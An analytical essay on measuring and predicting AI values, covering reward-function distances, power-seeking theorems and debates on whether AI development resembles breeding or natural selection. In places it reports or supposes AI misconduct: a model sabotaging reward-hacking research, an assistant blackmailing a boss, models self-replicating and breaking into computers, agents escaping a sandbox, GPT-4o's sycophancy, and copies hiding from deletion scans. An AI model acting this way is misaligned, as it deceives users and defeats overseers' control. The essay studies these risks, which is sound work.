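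A forced choice can turn a trivial leaning into a ranking. A parent who has to say which twin to save first might always name the one nearer the door, but that doesn't mean she loves that child more. A tiebreaker like this should stop mattering, though, when the choice is between ten lives and one. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and didn't estimate exchange rates between lives, so their result casts doubt on the ten-to-one figure without explaining how it arose. Training may also have encouraged the habit of choosing the midpoint, because most people would find that answer acceptable.

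Their other experiments used five leading models. On 180 questions from international opinion surveys, they reversed the order of the answers, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also had models compare job applicants' cover letters that had been rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. The models' preferences shifted when they had to give reasons first, and some preferences shifted when they played a careers adviser instead of a hiring manager.

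Models told to answer like people from a particular country didn't do so reliably. Even when software had optimised the prompts for this purpose, the models' answers differed from people's answers almost twice as much as different countries' answers differed from each other.

These results are evidence against inferring a model's values from a single questionnaire. They don't show that models lack stable preferences, and Khan and colleagues say that preferences may be stable in particular circumstances. Human answers also depend on wording. The two studies mostly measured different things, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other. One averaged over the order of the options and looked for consistency among many choices, while the other changed the format and looked for consistency between formats.

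In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used a language model to identify the values that Anthropic's model Claude expressed in real conversations. Claude most often expressed values suited to an assistant, such as helpfulness and professionalism. Other values appeared in particular settings, such as historical accuracy in discussions of disputed events. Real conversations are better evidence than questionnaires of what a model emphasises in ordinary use. But Claude may appeal to accuracy only because a good answer to a history question does so, and conversations provide little evidence of what a model would do if accuracy got in the way of a task.

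Asking a model to explain itself may not help. Heylighen cites *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, as a reason to think that models make up plausible explanations of their answers instead of reconstructing how they reached them. He also cites Takemoto's *Scaling laws for moral machine judgement in large language models* (2026) as evidence that models get better at moral reasoning as they get better at reasoning in general. But good moral reasoning in an answer doesn't guarantee good conduct.

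### Can any intelligence have any goal?

Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will* sets out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. His best-known illustration is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips.

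Heylighen rejects the thesis for real-world intelligence. Animals evolved to notice what matters to them, so what they know depends on what they value. He argues that any intelligence needs such a filter, because it can't examine every possibility. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess has some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers. A machine that judged every option only by how many paperclips the option would eventually produce would never finish calculating.

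Language models avoid this problem by directly producing plausible continuations, which they learned from human writing. Heylighen argues that because people's values shaped that writing, the models absorbed values along with knowledge. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation.

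Chess programs are a problem for the argument. They can't examine 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences either, so they concentrate on moves that are likely to win. This filter serves a single fixed goal and contains no other human values. Heylighen answers that such shortcuts depend on the type of problem and don't obviously carry over to the open world. That may be so, but people use broad knowledge for very different ends, as forgers and restorers of paintings do with much the same skills.

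The thesis is also a claim about what is possible, so the way today's models learned their values can't refute it. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model so that its choices matched those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new situations. Developers can therefore alter at least some of a model's preferences after it has acquired its knowledge. Heylighen's argument is stronger as a prediction that a model trained on human writing will start out with largely human preferences.

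Further training can weaken that prediction. Heylighen describes a model as choosing each step because it is plausible, which fits a model trained only to predict text. But developers also train agents by rewarding them for completing long tasks, such as getting a program to pass its tests after dozens of edits. The reward comes at the end and strengthens the steps that led to it, even if a human author would have found them implausible. If one approach fails, such an agent tries another, so we can often predict its behaviour better from the result it is working towards than from what people usually write.

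Heylighen would reply that the user still sets the goal and the agent can form only subordinate goals. But he accepts that an assistant trying to save a user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss. He expects developers to prevent this with safeguards, so he concedes that plausibility alone doesn't rule it out. And when Anthropic's model sabotaged work on detecting reward hacking, no user had given it that goal.

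An agent could pursue a goal persistently without being good at reaching it. Heylighen points to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, as an early sign that agents still do significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of computing power.

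## Measuring how far two sets of values differ

Suppose two systems each have a stable ranking of outcomes. To measure how far apart the rankings are, we need a list of outcomes that both systems rank. To measure how strongly each system prefers one outcome to another, we also need a scale. Finally, we need a reason for weighting some situations more than others. For example, two people who disagree only about torture agree on nearly everything if we count topics, but few of us would call their values similar.

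The simplest way to compare two sets of values is to count the pairs of outcomes they rank in opposite order. Three outcomes make three pairs, so someone who ranks them A, B, C disagrees with someone who ranks them A, C, B about one pair in three, B and C. This method gives a slight preference as much weight as a strong one.

### Utilities without a zero or a unit

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get a scale from choices between gambles. If someone's choices are consistent in certain ways, we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average utility.

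Suppose three people can spend their holiday at home (A), by a lake (B) or in the mountains (C):

| | A | B | C | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dora** | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| **Emil** | 100 | 101 | 102 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| **Fay** | 0 | 9 | 10 | 0, 0.9, 1 |

To rescale, we subtract a person's lowest utility from each of their three utilities, then divide by the gap between the highest and lowest. All three people prefer the mountains to the lake and the lake to staying at home. Dora and Emil are both indifferent between the lake and a coin toss that sends them to the mountains or leaves them at home, and they would make the same choice between any gambles on these outcomes. Fay would give up the lake only for a more than 90% chance of the mountains, so her preferences between gambles differ from theirs although she ranks the outcomes the same way.

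Utilities of this kind have no natural zero or unit, so we can add any number to all of one person's utilities, or multiply them all by any positive number, and they will still describe the same choices. Emil's numbers would describe Dora's choices just as well as her own do. We therefore can't conclude from his 100 for staying at home that he enjoys it more than she does, or from his smaller gaps that he cares less.

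Rescaling doesn't create a common unit, because the result depends on which outcomes are on the list. A fourth outcome, a week in a tent in the rain, might have a utility of −90 for Dora and 98 for Emil. Adding it shrinks the rescaled gap between home and the mountains from 1 to 0.1 for her and 0.5 for him, though neither has changed their mind about those two outcomes. A market in effect weights people's utilities by their wealth, which reflects what they can pay rather than how much they care.

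Fitness and money have natural zeros, which are no offspring and no money. Four young are therefore twice as many as two, but it is meaningless to say that Emil likes the lake 1.01 times as much as staying at home, because liking has no natural zero. Adding the same number of young to every finch also changes how far each type spreads. When the three types of finch left 2, 4 and 8 young, the last type grew from 20% of the population to 42%. If every finch had left two more young, that type would have reached only 34%.

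However, a natural zero doesn't determine what anything is worth. We can count a family's children and its dollars, but no fact about either settles how many dollars a child is worth. Someone would have to set that exchange rate based on their own preferences.

### Distances between reward functions

AI developers often train an agent on a reward function that software has learned from human judgements, and they want to know how far that function differs from what people value. The usual check is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains how this can mislead. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite.

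They therefore compare the functions directly, with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It ignores two kinds of difference that never change which policy is best. One is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. The other is potential shaping, which gives an agent a bonus for entering a place and takes it back when the agent leaves. If a robot earns 10 points for reaching the kitchen, a programmer might add 3 for entering the corridor on the way and subtract 3 for leaving it. In general, shaping changes the reward *R* for moving from state *s* to state *s′* by action *a* into

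*R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + *γ*Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where Φ is a number attached to each state and *γ* is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over a long run, the bonuses cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. Every route from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best route stays the best.

EPIC cancels shaping by correcting each reward for the average rewards available from *s* and from *s′*. It then converts the correlation *ρ* between the two corrected functions into a distance, √((1 − *ρ*)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

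The distance between two people's values depends on how we weight the outcomes as well as on their preferences. If we apply the last step to the holidays and weight the three outcomes equally, Dora and Emil are 0 apart, and Dora and Fay are 0.21 apart. If the lake gets 10% of the weight, and home and the mountains share the rest, Dora and Fay are 0.12 apart. If the lake gets none, they are 0 apart.

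For reward functions, these weights come from a coverage distribution, a choice of how much each possible step counts. Gleave and colleagues tested the effect of this choice with a reward function called Mirage, which they had designed to appear misleadingly close to the true reward. In a simulated maze, an agent had to go round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matched the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. When the steps came from random movements, which rarely reached that spot, Mirage was 0.017 from the true reward, closer than a function learned from examples, at 0.036. But agents trained on the learned function scored −5.5, almost as good as the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward, while agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4. When the researchers mixed random movements with those of an expert, the distance to Mirage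 rose to 0.397.

Comparing reward functions on every imaginable step can also mislead. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned reward functions outside their training data, where the rewards they assign can be inaccurate. For example, if nobody in the training data walks through a wall, the learned reward for doing so may be meaningless.

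EPIC also limits the loss from maximising the wrong function. If an agent follows the best policy for one function, its loss as judged by the other is at most

16*K* × (typical size of a reward) × distance ÷ (1 − *γ*).

*K* is at least 1, and is larger when the best policies often take steps that the coverage distribution rarely includes. The limit on the loss falls to zero as the distance does, but it can be loose. With *γ* = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100, and a distance of 0.01 guarantees only that the loss is no more than 16*K*.

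Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that this limit compares the loss with the size of the rewards, when it should compare the loss with how much the agent's choices can change the reward. If an agent gets 1,000 points whatever it does and can influence only one more, losing that point is the worst it can do, yet the loss is tiny compared with the total. Their family of distances, called STARC metrics, measures the loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. These distances also ignore how a reward is spread over the possible results of one action. If an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, the average reward is the same whether the rooms give 10 and 0 points or 5 each.

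A STARC distance is zero exactly when two functions rank all policies the same way. A small distance guarantees a small loss, and a large distance guarantees a large loss for some pair of policies. If we remove whatever doesn't affect the ranking from each function, we can picture what is left as an arrow. The distance then corresponds to the angle between the two arrows, up to constant factors. In the example of the three holidays, Dora's and Fay's arrows are about 25 degrees apart, while opposite preferences would be 180 degrees apart.

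Skalse and colleagues tested these measures on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small artificial environments. EPIC had a correlation of 0.78 with the actual loss, and a comparable STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86. In a larger simulation of a robot arm, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimate was about 0.9 for two equivalent functions, whose true distance is zero. The estimates still ranked four functions in the expected order, from equivalent to opposite, so at this scale they were better for ranking functions than for measuring the distances between them.

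A drawback of STARC distances is that they depend on how the environment responds to actions, so two reward functions can be equivalent in one environment and different in another. Gleave and colleagues give the extreme case of an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. All policies are then equally good, so no difference in values can cause a loss.

### Different ends, the same means

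These distances require reward functions we already know. For an animal, a person or a trained model, we would have to infer one from behaviour, and many different functions fit the same behaviour.

Values are hardest to tell apart by behaviour when systems with different aims need the same things. Two bakers may both work late and watch every cent, though one is saving for a yacht and the other for an orphanage. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources, whatever their ultimate goals. Bostrom made a similar claim in 2012 and called it the instrumental convergence thesis. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". The strategy-stealing assumption,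 that agents with good values can copy any winning strategy, also relies on the same means being useful for many ends.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the thesis a mathematical form. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle in one of two corners. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them and one of the corners does in the other four, so avoiding shutdown is best under most assignments. With nine corners, it would be best under 90% of assignments.

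The general theorem compares any two sets of options when one contains a copy of the other plus additional options. For any initial assignment of rewards to states, at least half of the ways of swapping those rewards between states favour the larger set, leaving aside ties. Turner and colleagues define power as the best result an agent could achieve, averaged over a range of reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, and a free choice between two permanent states has a power of 2/3.

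The proof covers agents that choose perfectly in a finite environment they can fully observe, though later papers extended it to some imperfect agents. It also gives equal weight to every way of swapping the rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good rewards, so some arrangements are more likely than others.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues against this counting. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either we can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all the states in Dreamland as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, but it means that we can't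 predict behaviour by counting states. He adds that an agent follows the values it has, and that we learn little from what it would do if someone shuffled them.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random. In any single decision, such desires are equally likely to favour either of two acts. The paper does find some bias towards acts with more predictable results, keeping one's desires and keeping options open. As an example of keeping options open, suppose an agent can take today's prize or wait and choose one of four others, and has no other preferences about waiting. Today's prize is the best of the five only a fifth of the time, so random desires usually favour waiting.

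But a bias towards options can lead an agent to risk its survival. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires is more likely to play, because the safe option leads to no further choices. Gallow also objects that Turner and colleagues leave out desires about the choice itself. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi might not want to interrupt its work to seize resources.

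Both critics distinguish what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he isn't going to spend his life trying to get it. Money would be useful to Thorstad too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of the thesis, arguing that power is a convergent goal in some sense, but that no such goal can rank all the options an agent might face. According to the paper, the thesis is likely to predict behaviour better where agents could gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

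These objections count against predicting that a particular AI will seize power. They help much less with inferring values from behaviour, which is difficult even if only some agents with different ends choose the same means. But the critics' examples also suggest which choices to study. Someone who turns down a profitable robbery reveals more about her values than someone who accepts a pay rise. We learn most when useful means conflict with other things an agent might want, and when the agent can do without those means. A baker who can barely pay her rent has to earn as much as she can, whatever she wants the money for. If she has money left over, we can see what she spends it on.

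### Which comparisons make sense

We can compare two rankings if they cover the same outcomes. For example, we could ask people the questions that Mazeika and colleagues put to language models and count the pairs of outcomes that people and models rank differently. We can also compare gaps within one set of preferences. For Fay, the gap between home and the lake is nine times the gap between the lake and the mountains, whereas for Dora the two gaps are equal. These ratios stay the same however we rescale the utilities.

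We can't use the same numbers to tell whether Dora wants to go to the mountains more than Fay does. People often make such comparisons, as when they give up a seat to someone on crutches, but they rely on knowing what pain is like and on having similar bodies. Both are much weaker evidence about a language model. Mazeika and colleagues' utilities have a unit of sorts, because they measure the gap between two outcomes relative to the randomness in a model's answers. But a model may always give the same answer without having a strong preference, like the parent who always names the twin nearer the door.

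To compare a person's preferences with natural selection's criterion, we can list the choices open to her, rank them by her preferences and by the number of offspring they would probably lead to, and see how often the two rankings agree. It makes little sense to ask whether evolution "wants" children more than she does, because natural selection has no wishes.

The measured difference depends on which situations we include. A liking for sex and sweet food would agree well with reproductive success in the situations foragers met, and less well where people have contraceptives and supermarkets. The foragers were much like the random explorers in the maze, who rarely came near the spot where Mirage differed from the true reward.

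## Whether AI development resembles natural selection or breeding

The conditions foragers lived in shaped human tastes, so predicting what AI systems will value requires knowing what selects them. Natural selection and breeding both work on inherited differences, but natural selection produced the cuckoo, which leaves other birds to raise its young, and breeding produced the spaniel. Writers on AI disagree about which process AI development resembles.

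### What varies and spreads in AI

At least four kinds of thing in AI might meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction: successive versions of a model, fine-tunes (model copies trained further for a particular purpose), prompts and agents.

| | How they differ | What a successor inherits | What makes some spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model versions** | Size, data, training methods | Designs, data and methods, sometimes parameters | Test scores, sales, a company's decision to release them |
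| **Fine-tunes** | Extra training | Most of what the original model learned | Downloads, fit with a user's needs |
| **Prompts** | Wording | The text, copied or reworded | Results, for whoever keeps or copies them |
| **Agents** | Model, instructions, tools, memory | Any of these, if someone or something copies them | Cost, reliability, profit |

Hendrycks argues that inheritance requires neither exact copying nor reproduction. Developers who train a model from scratch still reuse earlier designs, data and training environments, and a company that imitates a rival's agent carries some of that agent's behaviour into its own. Prompts can meet all the conditions for natural selection while the underlying model stays the same, as they did in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market.

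But the conditions are easy to meet. Boudry and Friederich note that ordinary consumer products vary, descend from earlier products and sell in different numbers. If AI also meets the conditions, we can expect some traits to spread, but we don't yet know which.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks starts from competition among companies and among armed forces. Those that hand more decisions to AI save money and time, so the others have to follow or fall behind. People check the AI's work carefully at first, but drop the checks after months without a mistake. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they will generally do better, and other companies will copy them. Once AIs design their own successors, many generations could pass in minutes. Which designs survive would then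 depend more on how well they spread than on what anyone intended.

Hendrycks's next premise is that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, which he defines as spreading one's own information, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour doesn't require bad intentions. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. Hendrycks gives an estimate that infanticide causes a quarter of cub deaths. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear, since its carriers would have fewer cubs of their own. Among AIs, he expects selection to favour deceiving people, gaining power and resisting shutdown.

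Animals sometimes help each other, mostly relatives or partners who are likely to return the favour. Hendrycks doesn't expect either kind of altruism to protect people from AIs. We aren't their relatives, and we would have little to offer in return once they surpassed us at everything. He compares adding people to a group of such AIs with adding toddlers to a jury.

So a careful developer who builds a kind AI hasn't solved the problem, because somebody else will build a less kind one that outcompetes it. Hendrycks says that natural selection "may" become a dominant force in AI development, and that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this.

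The argument is weakened by its broad use of the word "selfish". Hendrycks says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. A combine harvester is also selfish in that sense, and it is easy to agree that competition favours selfish machines. But his conclusion requires the narrower claim that competition favours machines that deceive people and escape their control, and whether that is true depends on who or what selects them.

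### The breeder's equation

Hendrycks deliberately ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection, on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. The arithmetic supports him. To predict how an average will change in one generation, biologists use the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the gap between the parents' average and the average of the whole population they come from. Heritability is roughly the share of that gap that reappears in the offspring.

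If the wheat in a field averages 60 cm tall, and a farmer who wants more straw sows seed only from plants that average 65 cm, the selection differential is 5 cm. With a heritability of 0.4, the response is 0.4 × 5 = 2 cm, so the next crop averages 62 cm. In the Price equation, the selection term would be 5 cm and the transmission term −3 cm, because some of the parents were tall only because of better soil. If there is no farmer but weeds shade the shorter plants, and the plants that set seed average 65 cm, the next generation also averages 62 cm.

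The direction of the change depends on who or what does the selecting, although the equation has no term for this. A farmer whose wheat keeps falling over in the wind can sow seed from plants that average 55 cm, and the next crop will be 2 cm shorter instead. Competition with weeds would still favour tall plants. Software can change faster than wheat under either kind of selection, because an exact copy of a model keeps all its parameters, so heritability can be close to 1.

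### Darwinian spaces and domestication

In a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Boudry and Friederich think that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses Lewontin's broad definition to argue that AI will be subject to natural selection. But he bases his expectation that AI will be selfish on wild animals, which evolved under selection that nobody directed.

A framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has been used to describe what lies between a wild population and a bred one. In 2009 he proposed placing populations in a "Darwinian space" instead of sorting them into Darwinian and non-Darwinian. Its dimensions include how accurately traits are copied and how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning whether small changes in an organism make small differences to its success. They also include how far reproduction is limited to special cells, such as eggs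 and sperm, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Most animals are clear cases of Darwinian evolution. Empires are marginal, because they can grow at each other's expense but don't have offspring. Most computer viruses are marginal too, because they multiply but have no source of variation.

Boudry and Friederich describe other differences between AI and wild animals. AI developers borrow freely from competitors, so lines of descent become tangled. New designs can also differ greatly from earlier ones instead of changing them slightly. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so it isn't clear that copying errors would supply much variation, and designers may introduce most of it on purpose.

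They consider it most important how far intelligent agents direct the process, especially the selection. Even if mutations are random, a breeder with a goal can decide which ones survive. They therefore compare AI with domesticated animals, whose reproduction people control. Many breeds of dog are meek because people killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. By this standard, current models are thoroughly domesticated, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models.

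Boudry and Friederich claim only that selfishness won't appear in AI systems by default while people control their reproduction and select for other traits. They stress that domesticated AI can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI systems for killing, much as people have bred dogs to fight.

Hendrycks would answer that competition leaves people no choice. Boudry and Friederich reply with the history of aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed fiercely. Passengers cared about safety, and regulators enforced it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed failures in the airline's security, and the resulting settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and engineers don't understand its inner workings, but they don't think this makes the selection blind. Breeders,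 too, knew nothing about genes for most of history, and they sometimes bred potatoes that turned out to be poisonous.

The reply refutes the inference from Lewontin's conditions to selfishness. It is less convincing as reassurance, because it assumes that buyers and developers can recognise the traits they don't want. The harm from a persuasive but unreliable adviser, unlike a plane crash, may go unnoticed for years.

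### "Evolvable AI"

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller and colleagues, similarly distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard of fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Programs have already evolved in small ecosystems of this kind. In a simulated world called Tierra, they copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and some evolved into parasites on others, although nobody had asked for this. The experiment ran safely inside a closed system, but it showed that even very simple programs can evolve to exploit each other.

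An evolving system doesn't need human-level intelligence to be dangerous. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no brain but manipulates the mammals it infects.

Müller and colleagues also doubt that domestication is a good model for breeding AI. People bred cows for milk and maize for larger cobs, and neither trait helps a cow or a maize plant escape. Developers select AI for cognitive ability. If they succeed, they could lose control of it, because that ability could help it escape or deceive them.

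Evolution among AIs could also be much faster than in nature, because an AI system might work out what to change instead of waiting for a useful mutation, as organisms must. Lo and Zhao distinguish three ways AIs could evolve. Selection among existing models or agents is Darwinian. If later models inherit what earlier ones learned, the process is Lamarckian, after the biologist who thought that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. In agent-directed evolution, the agent decides where to search for improvements.

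Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes another shortcut from the paper. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic by taking in genes from unrelated, resistant bacteria. Similarly, an AI system could predict which abilities it needs to survive and copy itself, then find and add code that provides them.

Any attempt to contain such a population could make it harder to contain. Suppose a million copies of a program are spreading, and 100 of them can hide from a scan that deletes 99% of the rest. Those 100 make up 0.01% of the population. If both kinds multiply equally fast between scans, the share that can hide rises to about 1% after the first scan, half after the second and about 99% after the third. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way.

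Müller and colleagues therefore focus on preventing uncontrolled reproduction from starting. They propose restricting replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing the selection pressures so that they don't favor deception. According to the institute, humans must keep complete, central control over the reproduction of AI systems.

*Robot Evolution* (2021) had made a similar proposal for physical robots. They would reproduce only at a special centre, which could limit the number made each day, test new robots before releasing them, and shut production down in an emergency. Such control is much harder for software, because anyone with a suitable computer can copy a model whose parameters are public.

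### Boudry's answer

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but doesn't think it is close. Quillette also published the essay in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. Boudry examines the Darwin Gödel Machine, the example that Müller and colleagues consider most innovative. This system picks a programming agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result on programming tasks. The agents get better at both the tasks and modifying themselves. But people chose the tests, and the tests largely determine which agents have successors, so Boudry counts the process as breeding.

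Müller and colleagues objected that control over AI is already scattered. When a company publishes a model's parameters, users and competitors can modify it, and some will select for engagement or for the ability to attack computers. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, done by many people, as it always has been with crops and dogs. He thinks variety makes it less likely that all AIs will end up selfish. If some users breed harmful AIs, the harm comes from what those people want, as it does when a tobacco company makes cigarettes more addictive.

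On intelligence, he points out that people have improved chess programs for decades without making them harder to control. The comparison isn't very strong, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent that can run commands and use the internet has other ways to act. Still, it shows that ability alone doesn't create a wish to escape.

Boudry thinks AI systems will probably escape at some point, by accident or because someone releases them. He compares them to computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with security software for decades without causing a true catastrophe. He expects people to use obedient AIs to hunt the escaped ones. He admits that humans drove several large animals to extinction, but says those animals had no intelligent allies. His prediction depends on defenders having enough time to respond, so he makes an exception for an AI that improves itself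 extremely fast.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) argues that even breeding under human control can fail, because developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour and could miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model fails disastrously once in a million tasks, 10,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem, but a billion tasks would produce about 1,000 failures. Boudry responded in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged animals by outward traits for thousands of years. That is true, but a single flawed AI model, unlike a dog, can be used in a million homes at once.

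The reply also mentions evidence that AI systems can already reproduce. Pan and colleagues (2025) reported AI systems that copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and Air and colleagues (2026) reported models that copied themselves by breaking into other computers. Müller and colleagues say that this ability didn't evolve, but that it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. They want regulation now, and appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution. He still supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can replicate themselves.

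### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, people controlled every step of OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model that many people used through ChatGPT, and still got a trait they didn't want, sycophancy. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI released it on 25 April, began to withdraw it on 28 April, and explained what had gone wrong a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

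According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

For example, suppose an honest answer scores 1 on the main reward and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 1. If the ratings count for 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.82 to 0.72. If they count for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.80 to 0.70, even though the answers and the people rating them haven't changed.

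OpenAI's test results before release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

Judged by who controls reproduction, this was clearly domestication. The update spread because OpenAI installed it, and it disappeared when OpenAI restored the earlier version. Nobody can restore an earlier version of a wild animal population. Sycophancy is also very different from a drive for dominance, and Boudry himself describes current AIs as helpful to the point of sycophancy.

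The case nevertheless weakens the idea that human selectors have foresight. Boudry and Friederich mention that Darwin described a middle stage between deliberate breeding and natural selection, which he called unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without planning to. ChatGPT's users did something similar when they gave a thumbs-up to flattering answers, since they were reacting to those answers without deciding what the next model should be like. Hendrycks had predicted that merely appearing useful could help an AI spread, and for a few days that seems to have happened.

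It also counts against part of what Boudry later wrote about deception. He argued that how well a language model deceives people once it is in use doesn't affect its future spread. As far as anyone knows, GPT-4o had no interests at stake, but users' ratings of answers fed into further training. A misleading answer that pleased users could therefore influence later versions.

### When AI would count as feral

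Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking an AI system for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances without human help.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or parameters persist from one copy to the next.
- Something changes them, such as rewriting or further training.
- Some variants do better than others, for instance because they earn more or avoid detection.
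- The system has access to the outside world, such as a web browser or rented computers.

Many systems have some of these properties. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market, the agents' prompts were inherited, varied and competed, but the researchers' software did all the copying. The models that broke into other computers could copy themselves, but their copying didn't show that any variant had outcompeted another.

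A commenter on *What Does AI Want?* cites a July 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The commenter regards the many temporary environments the agents set up as a form of replication. The break-in shows that agents can gain access nobody gave them. Evidence of evolution would also require copies that lasted, differed from each other and passed those differences on.

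The clearest sign of a move to an ecosystem would be a population of AI agents that nobody runs and that becomes harder to remove over generations. Another sign would be that the agents lose the traits people had selected for. A commenter on Boudry's essay notes that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because their ancestors were domesticated. Escaped AIs might also stay helpful for some time, so their behaviour just after an escape would be weak evidence of what they would become. Such an ecosystem would also meet Heylighen's condition for AI acquiring a drive of its own, which is selection for independent growth and copying.

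AI could also move in that direction without escaping. Suppose AI systems design, test and release their own successors, and the people in charge approve whatever scores best. Those people would still own the computers, but they would no longer choose which traits to keep. We could judge how much control people have by how often they reject or withdraw a new version that scores well, and by whether the unwanted trait then stays away. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is evidence of such control, but its decision to overrule the expert testers shows how a good score can replace a person's judgement.

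Rana and Singh want limits set before either change happens. They want no AI system to rent computing power or release itself without supervision, and they want developers to be able to revoke every variant of an agent. Developers would also record the descent of prompts, memories, tools and models, much as breeders keep pedigrees, so that investigators could tell whether a trait spread because someone chose it or because the variants that had it left more copies.

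## How competition removes values that cost something

A pedigree might show that a trait died out because the agents with it left fewer copies, even though everyone involved liked it. When the trait is a value, this process is value erosion, in which agents that make no sacrifices for the value outcompete agents that do.

In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), Scott Alexander explains the mechanism with a story about rats that reach an island full of food. At first they have time to make art. Then they multiply until the island can't feed them all, and some of each generation starve. Rats that give up art to look for food starve less often, so eventually no rat makes art, and any rat that takes it up again leaves few descendants. Food is as scarce as before, because all the surviving rats now search equally hard.

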